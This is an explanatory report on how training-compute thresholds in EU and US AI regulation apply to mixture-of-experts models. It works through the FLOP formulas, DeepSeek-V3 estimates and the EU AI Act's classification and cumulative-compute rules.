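# Compute-based regulatory thresholds and mixture-of-experts models

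## Compute thresholds and mixture-of-experts models: the basics

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or regulation. A developer who uses more than that number to train an AI model has extra legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangers. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 operations, and the American threshold is 10^26.

A mixture-of-experts model is an AI model that uses only some of its parts on each piece of text, so it takes fewer operations to train than a conventional model of the same size. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, describe such designs as "recently dominant" and attribute their adoption to the cost of computing at large scale. The thresholds therefore now have to classify many models designed to save operations.

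### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists of a very large number of parameters (also called weights), which are numbers arranged in layers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, transforms that list by multiplication and addition using each layer's parameters in turn, and then predicts the next token.

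Training sets the values of the model's parameters. A computer runs the model over a lot of text and compares each prediction with the actual next token. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Researchers call the average error the loss. Training a large model repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

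Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole of training is the training compute. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures the speed of a chip. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, which performs 312 trillion operations per second at its peak, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand such chips would take about a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs achieve perhaps half the peak speed, so reaching it in a year would take closer to two thousand chips.

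Training compute grows in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, because every parameter in an ordinary model takes part in a few operations for every token. Doubling either the parameters or the text therefore doubles the compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this as an advantage for a regulator, since one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for model size and data.

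It also means that a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. The Commission's examples include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

The phrase "every parameter takes part for every token" describes a dense model. Mixture-of-experts models, or sparse models, break that rule.

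Most current language models are transformers, an architecture in which each layer has two main components. An attention component carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts process each token.

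Suppose a token arrives at a layer with eight experts, two of which run for each token. By this point the token is a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by its own learned weights, and the result is one score per expert. Say that expert 3 has the highest score, 2.0, and expert 7 the next highest, 1.0. The other six drop out, and the computer does not run them at all. Experts 3 and 7 each process x just as an ordinary feed-forward network would. The layer then converts the two scores into proportions that add up to one, here 0.73 and 0.27, and blends the two outputs accordingly:

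y = 0.73 · E₃(x) + 0.27 · E₇(x)

E₃(x) and E₇(x) are the outputs of the two experts, and y is the layer's output. The softmax function does the conversion by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The next mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts, so the same token may go to experts 1 and 4 there, and the token after it may take a different route. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes this procedure as standard in current openly released models.

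Mixture-of-experts models save compute only by not running the experts with low scores. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the general idea back to the early 1990s. A 2013 version blended the outputs of all the experts in a layer, however small their share, so it had to run all of them. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few experts with the highest scores, and from 2020 on other groups at Google put layers of this kind into transformers.

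Experts usually sit on different chips, so selecting among them requires sending tokens back and forth between chips. Developers commonly add a term to the training objective to spread tokens evenly, since otherwise some chips would be overloaded while others stood idle.

### Total and active parameters

A sparse model's size can be measured in total parameters, which are all the weights it stores, or in active parameters, which are the weights that process any one token.

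A hypothetical model has eight experts per layer, two of which run for each token. The components that process every token, such as attention, have 2 billion parameters, and each expert has 1 billion across all layers. The model therefore has 2 + 8 = 10 billion parameters in total, of which 2 + 2 = 4 billion are active for each token. Its activation ratio, which is active parameters divided by total parameters, is 0.4. This is higher than the share of experts used (two in eight, or 0.25) because the shared components always run.

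Real models have the same structure. Mixtral 8x7B also runs two experts out of eight, and *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) lists it at 47 billion total and about 13 billion active parameters, an active-to-total ratio of about 0.28. Qwen3-30B-A3B, named for its total and active sizes, runs 8 experts out of 128 in each layer. It has 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters, so it uses about a ninth of its parameters for each token.

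Training compute scales roughly with the number of active parameters. The hypothetical model does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 4 billion parameters, while a dense model with 10 billion would need two and a half times as many operations on the same text. The developer still has to store all 10 billion parameters and keep them where the chips can access them, but a count of operations doesn't include this memory requirement.

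The architecture alone does not determine whether the invented model performs like a dense model of 4 billion parameters or one of 10 billion. Jha and colleagues trained dense and sparse models with equal active parameters on equal amounts of text, and the sparse ones had lower loss as long as the text did not repeat too often, so the idle experts do help. But Fedus and colleagues report that the largest of the 2017 models, with 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters, generalised worse than the smaller ones, so adding experts is evidently not equivalent to enlarging a dense model.

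### What a compute threshold is for

Developers release a great many AI models, but only a few could plausibly contribute to large-scale harm, such as by helping with weapons or automated hacking. Finding out what a model can do takes skilled people and time, so a regulator worried about these harms wants a quick, simple first test that sets aside the great majority of models and leaves a short list for closer evaluation.

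Heim and Koessler, who were both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that training compute is the best available measure for that first test. Their case rests partly on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found by training models of many sizes. These laws link more training compute to lower loss, which tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and more people come to rely on them, so their failures have more serious consequences.

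This is a chain of three correlations, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each is only loose. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least over part of the size range, and some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

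The other arguments for compute thresholds are practical, and they are stronger. A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model or from records of chip use. Training runs are so expensive that companies plan them in detail, so they know the figure roughly before training starts and can have security measures in place during the run. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the architecture or the data. More compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that hardware time for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and for 10^26 about $70 million, which leaves most university groups and small firms below the threshold.

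Capability tests track risk more closely than compute does, but they fail as a first filter. Nobody can run them until a model exists. Developers can choose favorable tests or build a model to underperform on purpose, and researchers disagree about what counts as an adequate test.

Heim and Koessler therefore propose two stages. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold should first have to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess the risks, all of which is fairly cheap. The evaluation results should then determine which costly safeguards the developer must adopt, and precautions taken in the meantime can lapse if they prove unnecessary. Regulation in other fields works similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a user count does not directly measure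 harm.

Later work has mostly accepted the idea of a filter, with varying degrees of support. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers compute thresholds a useful pre-screen that leaves everything after training ungoverned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is less supportive and advises against using training compute alone, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires and because training compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. The report concludes that such thresholds, if legislators use them at all, may work best as a cheap initial screen.

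A compute threshold can capture harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and the second error is harder to correct. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, after which the regulator can release it from further requirements. But a dangerous model below the threshold will not undergo the required tests unless the regulator has another way to bring it in.

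### The existing lines

| Training compute | Where | What the line marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Union | An indication that a model able to generate language, or images or video from text, counts as a general-purpose AI model |
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union | A presumption that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk |
| 10^26 operations | United States | Reporting to the federal government under a 2023 executive order, since revoked; the figure survives in state law |

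The two upper thresholds differed tenfold because the European one was meant to cover the leading models of the time and the American one only their successors. According to Heim and Koessler, the most advanced models in mid-2024 were between 10^25 and 10^26, and no developer had officially reported one above 10^26. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

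Sparse models are relevant to one argument for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer cannot easily evade a threshold, because using less compute produces a less capable model. They say this is true "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". They acknowledge that better methods reduce the compute needed, but they regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion.

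The paper mentions mixture-of-experts models only as an objection to a different measure, the number of parameters, which extra experts can increase without necessarily making the model more capable. The objection is fair, but when extra experts do make a model more capable, the parameter count rises while the operation count hardly changes. Because the law counts operations, models that deserve scrutiny could fall below the threshold. Whether they do depends on how much sparsity increases the capability gained from a given number of operations.

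## How the training compute of a sparse model is counted

Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that process each token, and D is the number of training tokens. For a dense model, N is the total number of parameters. For a sparse model, N is the number of active parameters, and using the total instead can make the estimate many times too high. DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its estimated training compute is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP based on active parameters, which is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP based on total parameters, which is above it.

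### Where the six comes from

Most of a model's parameters are weights stored in grids of numbers called matrices. A small matrix that turns three input numbers into two output numbers has six weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output. For each weight, the computer multiplies the input by the weight and adds the product to a running total for the output. That makes two operations per weight, or twelve for the whole matrix.

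The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. When the calculation gets back to this matrix, the computer has already worked out how much a small change in each of the two outputs would alter the prediction error. It then calculates the same figure for each of the three inputs, because they are the outputs of the previous layer. This takes another multiplication and addition per weight. To work out how to adjust each weight, it multiplies the figure for that weight's output by the matching input and adds the result to a total for the whole batch of text, which is two more operations per weight. The two passes together take 2 + 4 = 6 operations per weight for every token.

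The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). *CWM* (2025), a paper on an openly released model for writing code, derives the same six operations. By the same breakdown, running a finished model takes 2 operations per parameter, because it needs only the forward pass. Parameters that a developer freezes during further training take 4, because the computer skips the step that adjusts them.

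### Why only active parameters count

A weight adds to the training compute count only when a token passes through it, so the experts that the router doesn't select for a token add nothing for that token in either the forward or the backward pass.

All the experts do learn something over the whole of training, since different tokens go to different experts, and this can look like a reason to count all of them. But each expert processes only part of the text. Consider again the hypothetical model with 2 billion shared parameters and eight experts of 1 billion each, two of which run for each token. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, each expert gets a quarter of them. Adding up the work expert by expert gives

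6 × (2 billion × D + 8 × 1 billion × D/4) = 6 × 4 billion × D

which is what the formula gives with the 4 billion active parameters.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, say explicitly that N should be the number of active parameters. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the earlier paper with Koessler, is one of the four authors. The study is advice and does not state the Commission's position, although the expert pool behind it also commented on the Commission's guidelines.

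In the study's annex, Erben and colleagues give the training compute of a model with some frozen parameters as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D. The word "active" is easy to misread here. It has to mean the parameters that training still adjusts, since otherwise the formula gives the wrong total. Reading it in the mixture-of-experts sense would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, more than ten times too much.

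The active parameter count is easy to check when a developer publishes the architecture. DeepSeek gives 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters, and *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the components. Each of the 58 sparse layers has 187 million parameters for attention, 1.8 million for the router, and 257 experts of 44 million each. Each token goes through one expert that always runs and eight that the router picks. A layer therefore stores 11.5 billion parameters and uses about 585 million per token. Adding the three dense layers and the large matrices at either end of the model gives 671 billion total and 37.6 billion active parameters.

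Leaving out the input matrix lowers the active figure to 36.6 billion. This is defensible because the matrix is a lookup table, from which the computer reads one row per token with hardly any arithmetic. Researchers follow different conventions. Kaplan and colleagues left such tables out of N. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted the same training runs with three versions of the compute formula, and the exponent that describes how fast loss falls with compute ranged from 0.065 to 0.074. The choice of convention matters for research on small models, where the tables are a large share of the parameters. In DeepSeek-V3, the input table is only about 2.5% of the active parameters.

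### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is the step in attention that compares each token with the tokens before it. The formula covers attention's weights, but these comparisons use none. The number of operations they take per token grows with the length of the context, the passage that the model reads at once. *CWM* puts it at 6 · S · d · L, where S is the context length, d is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token) and L is the number of layers.

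Kaplan and colleagues treat the cost of comparing tokens as minor if the model's width is well above one twelfth of the context length. DeepSeek-V3 easily meets that condition. Its width is 7,168, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a context of about 4,000 tokens for the main training run, a twelfth of which is about 340. The comparisons still add more than one might expect, about 31 billion operations per token based on the published dimensions, because the model's attention component works with lists of numbers much longer than 7,168. The weights take about 220 billion, for a total of roughly 250 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from the company, reports the same total. The simple formula gives 6 × 37 = 222 billion, so the true figure is about 13% higher.

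At a context length of 32,000 tokens, the comparisons between tokens in DeepSeek-V3 take about as much arithmetic as the weights, and at 128,000 they take more than four times as much. DeepSeek trained the model at those lengths on only about 0.13 trillion tokens, under 1% of the total. By the same arithmetic, this stage adds about 10^23 FLOP, or 3%. Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta that saw very long passages in about 5% of its training. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They advise switching to a more detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

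The other omissions are smaller, at least in DeepSeek-V3:

- **The router.** Its weights are about 0.3% of the active parameters, and the 37 billion already includes them.
- **The extra prediction module.** During training, DeepSeek-V3 also learned to predict the token after next, using a module that *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists at 14 billion weights on top of the 671 billion. Most of those weights are in experts that sit idle for any one token, so the module adds only about 4% to the compute.
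- **Padding and dropped tokens.** Some training systems give each expert a fixed number of places for tokens. When an expert is full, further tokens skip it, and when it has places left over, the system fills them with zeros that the chips multiply anyway. If every expert had room for 25% more tokens than its average load, the chips would do about 25% more expert arithmetic than the formula counts. DeepSeek reports that it dropped no tokens.
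- **The optimizer.** This is the procedure that changes the weights after each batch, and it is the one step whose cost depends on total parameters. Assuming some fifteen operations per parameter, it takes about 10^13 operations per batch in DeepSeek-V3. The forward and backward passes take about 1.6 × 10^19, over a million times as many.

With everything included, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 rises from 3.3 × 10^24 to a little under 4.0 × 10^24, an increase of about 20%.

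### The two methods in the European guidelines

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have an annex on estimating training compute. Developers may use any method, and the annex describes two.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. In one of the annex's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, whose peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

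In the architecture-based method, the developer calculates the number of operations in one full pass, forward and backward, and multiplies it by the number of passes. The annex gives 6 · P · D as a shortcut for "some dense" large language models and defines P as the "total number of model parameters". It gives no shortcut for sparse models.

The annex excludes sparse models from the shortcut 6 · P · D, but their developers can still use the general rule, which is to count the operations in a pass. Idle experts perform no operations, so the count is based on active parameters. Putting a sparse model's total parameters into the formula would misapply the shortcut. A sentence in the annex saying so would have removed the doubt, since the definition of P can easily mislead anyone who reads the formula without the surrounding text.

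The annex also has a mistake in its test for when the shortcut is accurate. It treats a dense model as large enough if its number of *parameters* is well above one twelfth of the context length, and cites Kaplan and colleagues, whose condition concerns the model's *width*. For a context of 128,000 tokens, the annex's version requires well over 11,000 parameters. Every modern language model meets that condition, including ones for which attention accounts for most of the compute.

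A developer's estimate has to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer has to document the assumptions behind it. A reported figure of 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore mean that the true figure is just over the 10^25 threshold. Under the annex, all operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, which is the number of binary digits (bits) a chip uses for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles a chip's speed, but an 8-bit multiplication still counts as one operation.

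Erben and colleagues also recommend counting operations equally at every precision, arguing that precision makes little difference to a model's ability at a given number of operations. They are not entirely consistent, because they suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with 0.16 for experimental networks with one-bit weights. They derive this figure from energy use, and it would greatly reduce the compute counted for these low-precision networks.

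### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Those figures allow at least six estimates of its training compute.

| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 250 billion operations per token, including attention, × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 |
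| Chip-hours × measured speed of 385 trillion operations per second | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours × 16-bit peak speed × assumed 50% utilisation | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours × 8-bit peak speed × assumed 50% utilisation | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 6 × 671 billion total parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |

The last estimate, based on total parameters, is physically impossible. Even if every chip had run at its peak 8-bit speed for the full 2.788 million chip-hours, the hardware could have performed only about 2.0 × 10^25 operations, a third of that estimate.

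The 9.9 × 10^24 estimate needs more care, because it is just under the European threshold and a utilisation of 51% would put it over. Its use of the 8-bit peak speed has some support. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that most of the matrix multiplications ran in 8-bit precision, with attention, the router and a few other components at higher precision, and Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for the format in which training ran. But utilisation is a percentage of a particular peak, and the estimate combines the 8-bit peak with 50%, a utilisation typical of 16-bit training. Zhao and colleagues report a speed of 385 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak and so about 19% of the 8-bit peak. Using either peak with its matching utilisation gives 3.9 × 10^24.

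Assuming 50% utilization is a little generous for a sparse model, even relative to the 16-bit peak. Chips must send tokens to one another to reach the right experts, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes communication as the limit on training such models unless engineers specifically design around it. DeepSeek worked hard to overlap communication with arithmetic and still reached only 39%. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, so a default of 50% could be off by a factor of two or more.

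The close match between 3.7 and 3.9 × 10^24 confirms that DeepSeek's figures for tokens, hours and throughput are consistent with each other, but it doesn't independently confirm the 250 billion operations per token. The speed of 385 trillion operations per second appears to have been calculated from that same number, since multiplying it by the number of tokens processed per second gives exactly 385 trillion. The support for the 250 billion is that it can be calculated from the model's published dimensions.

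The most defensible figure for DeepSeek-V3 is therefore between 3.7 and 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, well under half of the European threshold. The simple formula with active parameters and the hardware estimate with the 16-bit peak are both within 30% of that range, but the two highest estimates in the table are not.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, whereas the Commission's guidelines require only one. In a set of 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study proposes averaging them, although the main text specifies the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean. For DeepSeek-V3, either mean of the two estimates, 3.3 × 10^24 and 5.0 × 10^24, is about 4.0 × 10^24. A better reason to require both is that a large gap between them exposes mistakes.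 A developer who mistakenly used total parameters for DeepSeek-V3 would have reported two figures that differed twelvefold.

If a regulator can use only one estimate, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based one, which works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. It suits sparse models in one respect, since idle experts take up no computing time and nobody has to decide which parameters to count. But it depends heavily on an honestly reported figure for utilisation, which outsiders cannot easily check, whereas parameter and token counts are public for some open models.

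### Counting reinforcement learning

The formula C ≈ 6 · N · D describes training on existing text. Developers now also use a good deal of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went into training after the initial stage.

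Writing an answer takes only forward passes, so each generated token costs about 2 operations per active parameter. Learning from a token costs the usual 6. This gives

C ≈ 2 · N · G + 6 · N · T

where G is the number of tokens the model generates and T is the number it trains on, counting repeats. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens and trains once on all of them. That takes 8 × 37 billion × 1 trillion, or 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9% of the simple estimate for DeepSeek-V3. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the answers, the total falls to about 1.0 × 10^23, and generation makes up more than three quarters of it. So it matters a great deal whether a count includes the discarded answers. The European Commission's guidelines do include discarded samples when a developer generates private training data, though which activities count in law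 is a separate question from how many operations they take.

Generation can take up a much larger share of the compute. Erben and colleagues analyse AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move involved a long search through possible continuations and took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

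Some methods also run a second, frozen copy of the model for comparison, which adds another 2 operations per active parameter for each token. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, a dense model that the Allen Institute for AI tuned on pairs of better and worse answers. At 8 operations per parameter, 150 million tokens come to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The original training took about 4 × 10^25, so this stage hardly registers. (The figure leaves out the cost of writing the answers in the first place.)

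Chip-hours are a poor guide to the compute used in reinforcement learning unless the developer measures utilisation separately for each stage. When a model writes text, the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and the DeepSeek-V3 report identifies memory access as the bottleneck at that stage. Applying a utilisation of 50% to those hours would overstate the operations, possibly by a lot. The formula, however, understates the operations used for attention, because reasoning models write very long answers. Erben and colleagues say they have limited insight into how companies run this kind of training and would need more technical detail to give definitive guidance on counting its compute.

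## How the EU AI Act classifies a sparse model

The EU AI Act puts models such as DeepSeek-V3 into one of two classes. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk also has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, or a comparable impact. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider from outside the EU has the same duties and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

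Neither definition refers to architecture, so the Act classifies sparse and dense models by the same steps. Most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's guidelines. They do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The 10^23 criterion

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numerical threshold. Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, comes closest to providing one. Under that recital, models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data should count as sufficiently general.

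The Commission's indicative criterion covers any model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A dense model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens, according to the formula 6ND.

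OLMoE, a sparse model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, has about 7 billion total parameters and 1.3 billion active ones. The institute trained it on about 5 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 1.3 billion × 5 trillion = 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than half of the criterion.

Recital 98 suggests the opposite, because OLMoE has more than a billion parameters, whether total or active, and 5 trillion training tokens is a lot of data. The recital is ambiguous for smaller sparse models because it does not specify which parameters to count. A model with 3 billion total and 500 million active parameters fits the description only if total parameters count. The Commission's criterion avoids this ambiguity by counting operations, which in effect means counting active parameters.

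A dense model can fall into the same gap between the recital and the criterion, as the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example does, but sparsity makes the gap much wider. A dense model with 7 billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens, whereas OLMoE would need about 13 trillion.

The criterion is only an indication, and the Commission allows for exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model if it can only transcribe speech, while a model below 10^23 FLOP is one if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission could therefore still include a model like OLMoE, which comes from the Allen Institute, a research non-profit, but it doesn't seem inclined to. It revised the figure after its public consultation because several of its original examples, all below 10^23 FLOP, were research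 models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

DeepSeek-V3, at a little under 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is far above the criterion. According to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a legal analysis from spring 2025, the provider of such a model has to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
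- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties. They lose that exemption if the model has systemic risk, so the systemic-risk classification matters more to developers of open models than to developers of closed ones.

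### The presumption above 10^25

Article 51 of the Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test for that in advance, so the law also uses training compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026.

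A sparse model can train on many more tokens than a dense model of the same size before it crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, so it would have crossed the threshold after 40 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek stopped at 14.8 trillion. A dense model with the same 671 billion parameters would have crossed it after about 2.5 trillion.

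Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects providers to estimate the model's total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they still have to track the model's compute for as long as they keep developing it. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at that figure.

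Erben and colleagues think that a developer typically knows for certain one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They point out that the regulator can't learn much about the risks of an untrained model, and they suggest further reports when training ends and when the model is final.

A provider can use its notification to contest the presumption, by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission then considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 and how the model compares with the most advanced ones at the time. It expects the level of capability that counts as "high impact" to change as models improve. The provider of a model that has only just crossed 10^25 and is well behind the most advanced ones should therefore have a reasonable case.

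The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's architecture and number of parameters. A sparse architecture is unlikely to help a provider's case, because a model with idle experts is, if anything, likely to be more capable than one would expect from its compute.

The Commission also does not accept the argument that a provider's safeguards have already dealt with the risks, because the upper class requires providers to assess and reduce those risks. A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

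The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class has four further duties. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess systemic risks throughout the model's lifetime and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

### What counts as cumulative compute

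The threshold applies to cumulative training compute. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and its guidelines list examples of what counts and what does not.

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
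| Earlier training of existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

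For the lower threshold of 10^23, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, which seems to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data.

A model's compute count continues after release because the Commission treats everything the provider does to it after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A new version built on old weights therefore adds to the existing count. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, for example, so the two share one count. If the estimate of about 20% for R1's later stages is right, the total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of the threshold.

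Distillation is the exclusion that can hide the most compute. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a dense teacher with 400 billion parameters, and the teacher then writes a trillion tokens of private training text. The company uses that text, along with other data, to train a sparse student with 20 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The student's cumulative compute includes:

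- 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP for writing the text;
- 6 × 20 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the student's own training.

The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. The 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher counts only towards the teacher's own total, because the teacher is a separate model.

If the company published the trillion tokens, it could also leave out the 8 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate them. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That reason makes sense for text found on the web, but less so for a company that generated the text itself and knows exactly how much compute that took.

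The compute used to generate rejected samples counts when the developer trains on the best of the batch, because finding the best required generating the rest. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the data, the compute doesn't count, because the researchers learned from the data but the model wasn't trained on it. Between these cases, the answer depends largely on how the developer describes its work.

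The last exclusion affects estimates based on chip use. To save memory, some training systems discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about 2 operations per active parameter to the usual 6. The chips perform this extra work, but the provider doesn't have to report it.

Like the Commission, Erben and colleagues include compute by default and allow specific exclusions. They also warn that any fixed definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that comply technically but defeat the definition's purpose.

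### Capable models below the threshold

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be in the systemic-risk class. The Act defines the class by whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that they do. On the Commission's reading, a model enters the class as soon as it has such capabilities, whatever its training compute.

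In practice, a provider below the threshold has little reason to conclude that its model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission is responsible for specifying, in further legislation, the tools and methods for measuring them. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would combine scores from many benchmarks into one measure, but it is only a proposal. The duty to notify the Commission also depends on compute. Under the guidelines, unless the Commission adds other indicators, a provider has to notify it only if its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or results from a sufficiently large modification of a model already in the upper class. A provider could therefore have a sparse model that legally belongs in the upper class without having to notify the Commission.

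The Commission can close that gap by designation, a formal decision that puts a particular model in the class. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August 2026.

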